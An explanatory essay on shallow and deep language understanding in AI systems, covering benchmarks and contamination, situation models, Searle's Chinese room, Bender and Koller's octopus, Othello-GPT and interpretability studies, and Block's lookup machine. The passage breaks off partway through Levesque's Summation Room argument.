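# Shallow and deep language understanding in AI systems, and how they cope with novel or adversarial text

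## How language models process text and how their understanding is tested

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. With further training, it can also answer questions and follow instructions, as ChatGPT and Claude do. Researchers often distinguish shallow understanding, which rests on patterns in how people use words, from deep understanding, which includes a representation of the situation a text describes. Most of the evidence about how well models understand text comes from tests in which researchers ask a model questions about a text and count the right answers. Interpreting the scores requires some knowledge of how a model produces an answer and what a test score measures.

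### Tokens and prediction

Language models process text in pieces called tokens. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), defines a token as a word or part of a word. In English, most tokens match words fairly closely because English makes up so much of the training text. In other languages, the pieces are smaller. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens. Capital letters can also change where a word splits.

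The program turns each token into a list of numbers (an embedding) and passes these lists through a neural network, a large web of simple computing units. The adjustable numbers inside the network are its parameters, or weights, and there are a great many of them: Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. Out of the network comes a probability for every token that could come next. After "So long and thanks for", in Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" gets 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33. The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the whole calculation again, until it produces a special token that marks the end of the response. The probability of a whole answer y₁, …, yₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product of single steps:

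P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A language model answers questions by the same procedure. Given "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", a good model assigns a high probability to "Charles" and then, once "Charles" is in place, to "Darwin". Jurafsky and Martin point to several kinds of training text that could each produce this answer: lists of factual questions with their answers, questions about who wrote other books, and the many pages about Darwin himself.

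### How training shapes the answers

Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model predicts each token in turn across an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. Models can learn a surprising amount from prediction alone. A model that reliably completes "The square root of 4 is" has learned a little mathematics, and one that completes a sentence about roses, dahlias and peonies with "flowers" has learned a fact about categories.

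Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. When someone asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers correct this with fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller and more carefully chosen material. Instruction tuning uses instructions with suitable responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses in which people, or another model, have marked one as better. A last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and rewards the model for correct answers. The stages after pre-training are together called post-training. The finished model's parameters stay fixed during use, so whatever it picks up from a prompt lasts only as long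 as the conversation.

Post-training also determines whether a model answers at once or writes out intermediate steps first. A model trained to write the steps is called a reasoning model, and the written steps are its chain of thought. The steps are ordinary tokens that join the text from which the model predicts its final answer, so a later step can build on an earlier one. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models trained from the same base model on the same mix of data, an "Instruct" version with the reasoning traces removed and a "Thinking" version that writes a chain of thought. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents a family of models published together with their training data. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, from which separate "Think" and "Instruct" lines descend, to follow changes from one training stage to the next. Such pairs are useful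 for studying understanding because the two models share their pre-training, so if one does better on a test, the cause lies in post-training or in the written steps.

### What a benchmark score measures

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models and breaks each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct number. Because only the final number is scored, a chain of thought full of mistakes earns full credit if it ends on the right number.

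The usual score is accuracy, the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. It means little without the chance level, the accuracy that pure guessing would reach. With k equally likely options this is 1/k, so 25% on a four-option test. The well-known benchmark MMLU, for example, has 15,908 questions in 57 areas, many of them from human exams, and its sample questions offer four options. Suppose a model can work out a share p of such questions and guesses blindly at the rest. Its expected accuracy is

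A = p + (1 − p)/k

A model that can solve half the questions on a four-option multiple-choice test and guesses at random on the rest will score 62.5% on average. Random guessing almost never succeeds on tests such as GSM8K, where the model has to write the answer itself.

Small differences between scores can also be due to chance. The standard error of an accuracy A on n independent questions is roughly √(A(1 − A)/n). At 80% accuracy, this is 4 percentage points on a 100-question test and about 0.3 points on a test the size of MMLU, so a two-point lead may be due to chance on the short test but is unlikely to be on the long one. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

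What a test score means also depends on where the questions come from. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the traditional method, in which data is split into a training set and a test set, builders do anything they like with the first, and their models are ranked on the second. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that the split should be random so that both sets come from the same distribution, meaning that one process generated all the items and one process sampled them. In symbols, with X for the question and Y for the answer, P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y). Test accuracy then estimates how often the model will be right on new items from the same source, as *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) sets out. The statistics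 do not guarantee similar accuracy on items from other sources.

When new questions come from a different source than the test questions ("out of distribution"), accuracy may hold up or collapse, and the old score can't be used to predict which. Geirhos and colleagues show why with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In its dataset, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved to other corners, because it had learned the positions. More pictures with the original layout could not have revealed this, since a rule based on shape and a rule based on position score the same on them.

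BERT, a language model of the late 2010s, lost more than 20% of its accuracy on language-understanding tasks when the test items came from a different distribution, according to *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022). That result is dated, but any model's score on one kind of test item may not predict its performance on another. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high AIME score would not predict performance with larger numbers. Success on a second dataset is also weak evidence by itself that a model isn't relying on shortcuts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) compared question-answering datasets and found that training and test sets often share the same misleading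 cues, so a model can do well on both by using those cues.

Today's models have largely lost the clean split between training and test data. Nobody draws test questions at random from the web pages used in pre-training, and outsiders often cannot find out what the training data included. *Position* (2025), which recommends competitions as the best way to evaluate generative AI, argues that these models break the traditional paradigm and that the field needs a broader idea of generalisation. An MMLU score still records how a model did on the benchmark's 15,908 questions. Any larger claim, such as that the model understands medicine, needs a separate argument that the test has what psychologists call construct validity, meaning that its questions represent the ability. Researchers often skip this argument, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes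 that they mostly report benchmark results as if the results were the capabilities.

### Three common types of question

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the premise, relates to a second, the hypothesis. A premise might be "Nadia sold her car last spring and now cycles to the office." *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) defines three labels for the relation. If the premise is true, an entailed hypothesis must be true, a contradicted one must be false, and a neutral one could be either.

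- "A person sold a vehicle." The premise entails this.
- "Nadia never goes to the office." The premise contradicts this.
- "Nadia sold her car to save money." The premise leaves this open.

Small differences in wording can greatly change a sentence's meaning. "She didn't promise to help him" leaves open whether "She promised not to help him" is true, although the two sentences share nearly all their words.

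*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) made the task practical for machine learning by providing 570,000 human-written sentence pairs. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) describes a later dataset, MultiNLI, for which workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. The labels are therefore equally common, and guessing is right one third of the time. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) found that, because of this way of collecting sentences, a classifier can often pick the right label from the hypothesis alone, since words such as "never" tend to go with contradiction.

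In a reading comprehension test, the model gets a passage and a question about it. The passage might read, "The ferry leaves at nine. On Sundays it leaves an hour later. Tom reached the pier at half past nine on Sunday." A system can answer "When does the ferry leave on weekdays?" by copying "nine" from the text. "Had Tom missed the ferry?" is harder because the passage doesn't state the answer (no). The system has to work out that the Sunday ferry leaves at ten and that Tom arrived before then. A benchmark would count each question as one item.

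Arithmetic word problems require calculation as well as comprehension. In one GSM8K problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. Four times 24 is 96, and 96 divided by 16 is 6, so each person gets 6 cookies.

### One right answer, several explanations

A model that answers "6" may have represented the batches, the people and the sharing, and calculated the answer from them. It may instead have memorized the problem during training, since GSM8K is public, or applied a crude rule about the numbers in the text that happens to work. Each case earns one point, so even a total score over thousands of problems does not show which of these methods the model used.

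Human exams have the same weakness. Geirhos and colleagues describe two history students: Alice, who has spent weeks trying to understand Hannibal's campaigns, and Bob, who memorized the chapter the night before. The exam asks how many elephants Hannibal had. Bob gets the better grade, and anyone who looks only at grades will think he is the better historian.

Memorization is hard to rule out because test questions or their answers may appear in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common sources: benchmark files collected along with the rest of the web, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, and fine-tuning data that resemble them. Contamination is usually unintentional, but some developers add test items on purpose to raise their scores. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning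 for Decontamination* (2026) separates exact contamination, where the test item appears word for word, from syntactic contamination, where it is altered, for instance by paraphrasing. A search for identical strings misses paraphrases. Yet the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports experiments in which masked or otherwise altered test items raised scores almost as much as clean examples did.

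Contamination makes a right answer weaker evidence of ability, though it does not prove that the model memorised anything. It is especially hard to check for in closed models because, as *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes, their developers do not disclose the training data. Models tested on GSM8K did markedly worse on a new set of similar problems, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. They still judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics. That seems fair, since an inflated score can still reflect a good deal of real ability.

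Researchers can investigate how a model reached an answer by using a perturbation, a controlled change to a test item, to see whether the answer changes when it should and only then. The cookie problem illustrates this with three imaginary systems. The first works out the situation. The second returns a stored answer whenever the text looks familiar. The third follows a crude rule, reading "dozen" as 12, multiplying all the numbers except the last, and dividing the result by the last.

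| System | Original problem | 24 people instead of 16 | Original plus "3 of them are children" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the situation | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Returns a stored answer | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Follows the crude rule | 6 | 4 | 512 |
| Correct answer | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The original problem can't show whether a model is recalling a stored answer, applying the crude rule or calculating. Changing the number of people makes recall fail but not the crude rule, while adding the irrelevant sentence makes the crude rule fail but not recall. A real model may mix these methods, calculating some answers and recalling others.

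Wrong answers need to be interpreted with the same care. A model can understand a problem and still be marked wrong because it made an arithmetic slip or put the answer in the wrong format, and 21.1% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review require specific output formats. Perturbed questions also become less reliable as tests over time. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new benchmarks quickly spread through code repositories, forums and derived datasets, where developers collect text for the next round of training.

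## What shallow and deep understanding mean

Someone who solves the cookie problem properly keeps track of the batches, the people and the sharing. Psychologists have studied this ability in human readers for decades. *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work to distinguish two levels of understanding.

Shallow understanding is a representation of a text based only on knowledge of how people use language. The reader recognizes the words, works out how they fit together and combines them into a meaning for the whole sentence. This is more than matching strings of letters, because the representation stays much the same across paraphrases and even languages. But it is not connected to the reader's experience or wider knowledge of the world. Deep understanding adds a model of the people, objects, places and events in the text, and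 that model can draw on general knowledge, personal memories and the senses.

The sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine, and a reader may notice that it makes no sense only when trying to work out what it compares.

### Situation models

A deep reader builds what psychologists call a situation model. It represents the characters and objects in a text, where they are, what the characters want, and how events follow and cause one another. Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) gives an example. A man orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, nearly everyone will say no, although the story never mentions eating. To answer, the reader has to know that people dislike burnt food and normally pay for what they eat, and has to fit the man's anger and exit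 into one course of events.

A system could also answer "no" without a situation model, since in ordinary writing people who storm out of restaurants have rarely enjoyed their meals. The difference would show if the story added that the man had eaten half the burger before he complained.

### Evidence from the brain

Casto and colleagues tie the two levels to different parts of the brain. A network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, typically on the left, responds when people listen to speech, read or talk, but not when they do arithmetic, listen to music or reason. They hypothesize that this core language system builds only a shallow representation, and that deep understanding requires "exportation", in which the brain passes the information on to other areas that model minds, objects and places or hold perceptual and motor representations.

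Their main evidence that the language system is shallow comes from brain imaging. The system responds just as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to "Sally went to the park to walk her dog". Both are grammatical, but only the second describes something that could happen, so the system's activity doesn't seem to depend on knowledge of the world. People with severe damage to their language areas can also keep their conceptual knowledge. Responding to implausible sentences is useful because people often tell each other surprising things, such as that owls don't have eyeballs, and a listener has to represent a claim before deciding whether to believe it. However, response strength is a coarse measure, and two sentences could produce equally strong responses even if the details of the activity differ.

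The evidence for exportation is strongest for thinking about other people's thoughts. An area near the junction of the right temporal and parietal lobes responds strongly when someone reads about a character's beliefs, even if no question follows. It does not respond this way to a logically similar passage that requires an inference about a physical representation. The evidence is weaker for physical reasoning and places, and researchers still disagree about when words such as "kick" activate motor areas. Nobody knows whether the brain's face area responds when a person reads a detailed description of a face.

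Casto and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that some studies have found no exportation. They add that activity in another brain area doesn't prove the reader succeeded, because a person can try to picture a confusing description and fail. The distinction between shallow and deep understanding is useful even if their account of the anatomy is wrong.

Casto and colleagues regard early language models such as GPT-2, from 2019, as the clearest examples of AI systems with only shallow understanding. GPT-2 had mastered many of the patterns of language but was poor at using language to do things. They don't extend this verdict to later models. Developers can connect a language model to vision models, physics engines, logic provers and better memory, which makes the system more like a brain with several specialized parts. Some models trained on text alone have also developed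 separate internal parts, which nobody designed, for language and for other kinds of thinking. Casto and colleagues see no consensus yet on which kinds of meaning a system can learn from language statistics.

### Formal and functional competence

Several of the same researchers had earlier drawn a related distinction between formal and functional linguistic competence in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023). They define formal competence as knowledge of the rules and statistical regularities of a language. It includes knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are asleep" rather than "is asleep", and that English speakers reject "a days" but accept "a beautiful five days in New York". Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world. It requires at least four capacities that are not specific to language: formal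 reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and social reasoning.

The ability to think can survive severe language loss. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and find their way through complex social situations.

Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words, and how they combine in a sentence, as formal competence. They count general conceptual knowledge, which a person can also use to interpret a picture, as functional competence. This division matches the one between shallow and deep understanding fairly well, though formal and functional competence are abilities, while shallow and deep understanding are kinds of representation. Casto and colleagues concede that the exact boundary is hard to locate for meaning.

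Older language models could handle the form of a construction without being able to use its meaning. For example, they did well with the pattern "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but when told that the syntax was better, they could still have trouble inferring that the semantics was better too. In April 2024, Mahowald and colleagues concluded that the models of the time, up to GPT-4, had near-human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. Developers have since released several generations of models.

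*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) disputes the distinction. It argues that separate brain mechanisms in adults don't show that language and thought develop separately, and that language may shape thinking in ways that studies of aphasia don't test. This is a reasonable objection to a strict separation in people, but it matters less for AI, where researchers can test grammar and reasoning separately however the two are related in the human brain.

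### What depth does not mean

Before today's models, language engineers used "shallow" and "deep" in another sense. Shallow parsing divides a sentence into chunks, such as noun phrases, without working out its full structure. Deep linguistic processing applies a detailed grammar to produce a complete analysis, often with a logical formula for the sentence's meaning. A system that produces a perfect formula can still have only shallow understanding in Casto and colleagues' sense, because the formula for "The man transfers the wet glue from one piece of wood to another" need not include the fact that glue sticks to fingers. The "deep" in "deep learning" refers to the number of layers in a neural network and is unrelated to either sense.

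Understanding also differs from knowledge. Many philosophers hold that understanding something means seeing how its parts connect, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts from this view. Someone can know that ice floats and that pipes burst in winter without seeing that both happen because water expands when it freezes. Reasoning is also possible without understanding. Anyone told that all wugs are blickets and that Tom is a wug can conclude that Tom is a blicket without having any idea what a blicket is.

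Whether a system is conscious is a separate question from whether it understands language. A dog presumably has experiences but doesn't understand English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* makes the same point about an imaginary robot with the consciousness of a dog. Philosophers disagree about whether anything could understand language without having experiences, but researchers can study how well a system represents a situation without settling that dispute.

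### Breadth and depth

Two early programs show that a system can cover many subjects shallowly or one subject in considerable depth. ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, would talk about anything. It looked for keywords in the user's sentence and filled in a template, so if a user mentioned their mother, it might ask to hear more about the family. It had no model of the mother or of what she had done. People became attached to it anyway (Bender and Koller, 2020, *Climbing towards NLU*).

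Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, from the early 1970s, could discuss only a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, but it kept track of where every object was. When told to stack one block on another, it could first clear away whatever was on top of them, and it could later explain why it had moved an object.

ELIZA was therefore broad and shallow, while SHRDLU was narrow and deep. Today's language models are extremely broad, but that doesn't mean they are equally deep. A high MMLU score is mostly evidence of breadth, and a model may have a good situation model in some areas and hardly any in others.

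### What deep understanding looks like in behaviour

There is no agreed way to measure the depth of understanding from behaviour, as Casto and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a system with deep understanding of a text should give answers that

- stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't,
- change correctly when the meaning changes, and
- remain correct in situations the system has not met before.

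Suppose a text reads, "Ana put her keys in the blue bag and carried it to the car." The keys are in the car. The same is true if the text instead reads, "The blue bag, which Ana took to the car, had her keys in it." But if Ana tips the contents of the bag onto the hall table before she leaves, the keys are in the hall. A system that handles these cases should also handle versions in which a diver's net and a boat replace Ana's bag and car.

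Consistent answers are weak evidence of understanding by themselves, because a program that answers "in the car" to everything would also be consistent. Paraphrases are also a weak test of depth, because a system with a shallow representation can still handle them. The most informative changes to a text are those whose effect has to be inferred from the situation. For example, the sentence about the hall table never mentions keys, so the reader has to work out that they fell out with everything else.

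This definition is for practical use. A machine that looked up a stored answer to every possible question would also satisfy it, and some philosophers deny that any pattern of answers is enough for understanding.

### The Chinese room

Searle is the best-known of these philosophers. His target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories such as the one about the hamburger. Some AI researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the stories. Searle asks the reader to imagine him locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. He receives batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for matching symbols by their shapes and handing back other symbols. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers. In time his answers become indistinguishable from those of a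 native speaker.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. The person in the room does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. The person's answers are as good as a native speaker's.
3. The person doesn't understand any Chinese.
4. If someone can run the program without understanding Chinese, then running the program is not enough for understanding.

Searle concludes that no program is sufficient for understanding. He applies this to ELIZA, SHRDLU and any other computer simulation of the mind. He accepts that people can understand to different degrees, as he understands English better than French and French better than German, but he says the computer's understanding is zero.

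Searle concedes to his opponents that the Chinese room's answers are perfect, so better performance by real machines can't refute him. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* claims that large language models fatally undermine his argument, but showing that would take more than good answers.

It seems safe to say that the person in the room understands no Chinese, but this may be less informative than the story makes it look. Llama 3.1 405B needs roughly 405 billion multiplications, one per parameter, to produce a token. A person in the room doing one multiplication per second would take about 13,000 years to produce that token. Intuitions about a person with a rulebook may not be a good guide to a process on that scale.

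The best-known objection, the systems reply, holds that the person is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the person could memorize all the rules and do the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender can reply that the man now contains two systems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle objects that the English system connects the word "hamburger" with hamburgers, while the Chinese system only connects one squiggle with another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reports that he also argues such reasoning would imply that minds are everywhere, since his stomach could count as processing information too.

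Searle is right that adding paper to a man does not obviously add understanding. But his answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him can, which is what the systems reply disputes. A single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain doesn't understand Chinese either, though the speaker does. Neither side can settle the disagreement by describing the thought experiment again.

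Another objection, the robot reply, is that the person lacks causal contact with the things the symbols stand for. A robot with cameras and hands would have that contact. A defender of Searle can answer that the camera's signals would reach the person in the room as more symbols. Searle accepts that a machine could think if it had causal powers equal to the brain's, but this leaves open which powers are relevant.

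### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller make an argument that is closer to language models, because it concerns what a system can learn from its training data. They use "form" for any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation

M ⊆ E × I

that pairs each expression e in E with the communicative intents i in I that people can use it to evoke. To understand e is to recover i. The intent often goes beyond the conventional meaning of the words. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that the photographer wants a hand inside the coat.

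In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It later cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, and O replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did after similar messages. When an angry bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks for help, O can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

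Their reasoning comes down to four claims.

1. To understand an expression is to recover the communicative intent behind it.
2. Communicative intents are about something outside language.
3. A language model learns from form alone.
4. Form alone doesn't provide enough information to learn how form relates to intent.

If these claims are true, a language model can't learn meaning from its training, so anyone who disagrees has to reject at least one of them.

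Bender and Koller define understanding as the recovery of intent, but it can be defined in other ways. In another family of theories, which Beckmann and Queloz draw on, a concept gets its content largely from its connections to other concepts. Nobody has the concept "bachelor" without connecting it to "man" and "unmarried", and written text is full of such connections. Bender and Koller's definition fits conversation better, where what the other person wants matters a great deal.

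It is hard to deny that intents are about something outside language, but that something need not be physical. Bender and Koller include abstract worlds such as bank accounts and computer file systems. An octopus that cannot see the islands is at less of a disadvantage when the subject is a bank balance.

Unlike GPT-2, many current systems are not trained on form alone. Post-training adds human judgements and rewards for correct answers, and some models also train on images. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, so their argument doesn't directly cover these systems. It still matters for them because most of their training is predicting text.

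The main dispute is over how much can be learned from form. Bender and Koller describe A and B's messages as a projection of their intents into linguistic form, so the messages must carry some trace of what A and B were talking about. O had also overheard only two people's daily chat, whereas a language model trains on a large part of the web, including many pages about bears, sticks and weapons. Such a model might give A good advice and still be unable to pick out a coconut from a row of objects. Knowing how things relate to one another is different from connecting words to those things, and a model may learn the relations from text much better than it learns the connection to objects.

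Some people infer from the octopus argument that a system trained on form can't acquire any model of the world. Researchers can test this stronger claim by looking inside a network.

### Models of a world inside a network

Beckmann and Queloz review such studies and sort the findings into three levels of understanding. A system has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it represents the current state of the world and updates that representation when the world changes. It has principled understanding if it replaces a collection of separate facts with a rule that links them.

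A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet illustrates the conceptual level. A feature is a direction in the space of a network's internal numbers through which the network has learned to represent a property or thing. Researchers at Anthropic found one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input is its name, a description such as "the colored bridge in SF", a text in another language or a picture. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that the feature affects the output and doesn't merely correlate with mentions of the bridge. However, Claude 3 Sonnet was trained on images as well as text, so the result doesn't show what a model can learn from form alone.

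Othello-GPT is a much clearer example. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small language model on transcripts of the board game Othello, which list moves such as E3, D3 and C5. The model never saw a board or the rules. In Othello, a player must trap the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour, so the list of moves doesn't directly show each disc's current colour. The trained model nearly always produced legal moves, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had left out of the training data. Those games made up a quarter of all possible games.

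To find out whether the model represented the board, Li and colleagues used probes. A probe is a small separate program that tries to predict a fact from a network's internal numbers. A linear probe takes the list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant and reads the sign of the result:

w · x + b > 0

If a linear probe can identify the state of a square on the Othello board, the network stores that information in a simple form. In the first study, linear probes for black and white discs failed, while more complicated probes got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong. It remained unclear how much of the board state the network itself represented, because a complicated probe can compute much of the answer. Nanda and colleagues then looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and linear probes recovered the whole board almost perfectly. Both teams also changed the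 network's internal representation of a square, and the model then produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

These results refute the claim that training on form can't yield a model of any world. The model was trained only on strings of move names, yet it built a representation of the board and relied on it. But an Othello board has 64 squares with three possible states each, and a transcript determines the state of every square exactly. Ordinary text, by contrast, leaves out most of what happens and includes mistakes and lies. The model also never connected its squares to wooden discs, so the results don't refute Bender and Koller's claim about intents and real things.

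### Tracing steps and calculations

By 2025, researchers could follow parts of a calculation in a commercial model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", although the prompt didn't mention Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had therefore used the intermediate fact that Dallas is in Texas, though it also used a more direct link from Dallas to Austin at the same time.

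Claude does simple addition in a similarly mixed way. For 36 + 59, Beckmann and Queloz describe one mechanism that puts the sum at around 92, another that finds the ending 95, and a third that finds the final digit 5. Together they produce 95. None of them carries out the procedure children learn at school. This is more than guessing, since finding the last digit correctly for any pair of numbers is real arithmetic, but the correct answer depends on several partial methods agreeing.

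A small network that Nanda and colleagues trained shows what a single general method looks like. They taught it addition modulo 113, in which the numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. At first, the network memorized the training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new examples rose to nearly 100%. It had learned to represent numbers as angles on circles. In simplified form, each candidate answer c to the sum a + b gets the score

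score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over a few whole numbers k. For 55 + 71, the answer 13 gets the maximum of 1 from every term. With k = 1 alone, the neighbouring answers 12 and 14 score 0.998, which is too close for comfort. Larger values of k separate neighbours better but create false peaks. With k = 2, for example, the wrong answer 69 scores 0.998, but with k = 1 it scores almost −1, so it loses once the terms are added. The network used five values of k.

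Nanda and colleagues found that the general method had formed before accuracy on new examples rose. Accuracy rose while the network was discarding its memorized answers, under a training penalty on large weights. This is strong evidence that a network can move from memorizing cases to computing a rule. But it comes from a toy network trained on a single task, and large models have room to keep both the memorized cases and the rule.

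### Several mechanisms at once

Large models seem to keep both shallow and deep mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms: some memorize, some follow crude rules of thumb, and some represent situations or principles. These mechanisms often run in parallel. Even Othello-GPT relies on local rules for particular squares and on the stage of the game, and it appears to use its internal representation of the board less in the final moves, when simpler rules work nearly as well.

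Merullo and colleagues separated some of these mechanisms by removing the parts of a model that mattered only for particular inputs. The model became worse at reciting training text and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions about a text it was given.

It is therefore better to use "shallow" and "deep" to describe how a model handles a particular task than to label the whole model. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models have some internal structures that deserve to be called understanding. Searle could accept all the findings and still deny that models understand, because he holds that no program is enough for understanding. The findings are still good evidence for the narrower claim that a model sometimes represents the situation in a text.

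A model with a good mechanism can still give a bad answer, because other mechanisms can override it. Researchers studying syllogisms found a part of a model that processed logical form correctly. But the model was less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than an equally valid one that all apples are fruits, because other mechanisms responded to the absurd content and overrode the logic.

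## How recall can compensate for limited understanding

Recall means producing stored information, whether from a database, retrieved documents or a model's trained weights. A system that has stored the answer to a question doesn't have to work it out, so a large store can make up for a lot of missing understanding. The extreme case is a machine that has stored every answer it will ever need.

### A machine that looks up every reply

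In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes a machine that converses by recall alone. A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every one in which one party's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

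The machine then works as follows.

1. A judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on.

The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His brilliant moves are no evidence that he is good at chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

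*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with Block's stipulation that every reply is sensible, although the machine would have no replies left if the conversation ran past the one-hour limit.

A more obvious problem is the size of the list. Block considers an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. That is fair for his purpose, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to build the machine. He accepts that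 tricks for saving memory would only postpone the point at which the list becomes too large, since the machine is meant to "substitute memory for intelligence".

### A table for adding numbers

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Hector Levesque uses the problem of size to answer Searle's claim that he could memorize the Chinese room's rulebook and still not understand Chinese. Levesque argues that this depends on the book. Since nobody knows what a rulebook for Chinese would contain, he describes a simpler "Summation Room", in which a person who can't add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return the sum.

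One possible rulebook, Book A, has a chapter for every possible first number, a section in each chapter for every possible second number, and so on down to the twentieth. The person follows the numbers to the right entry and copies out the sum printed there. A ten-digit number has 10¹⁰ possible values (counting those that start with zeros), so the book needs

(10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries.

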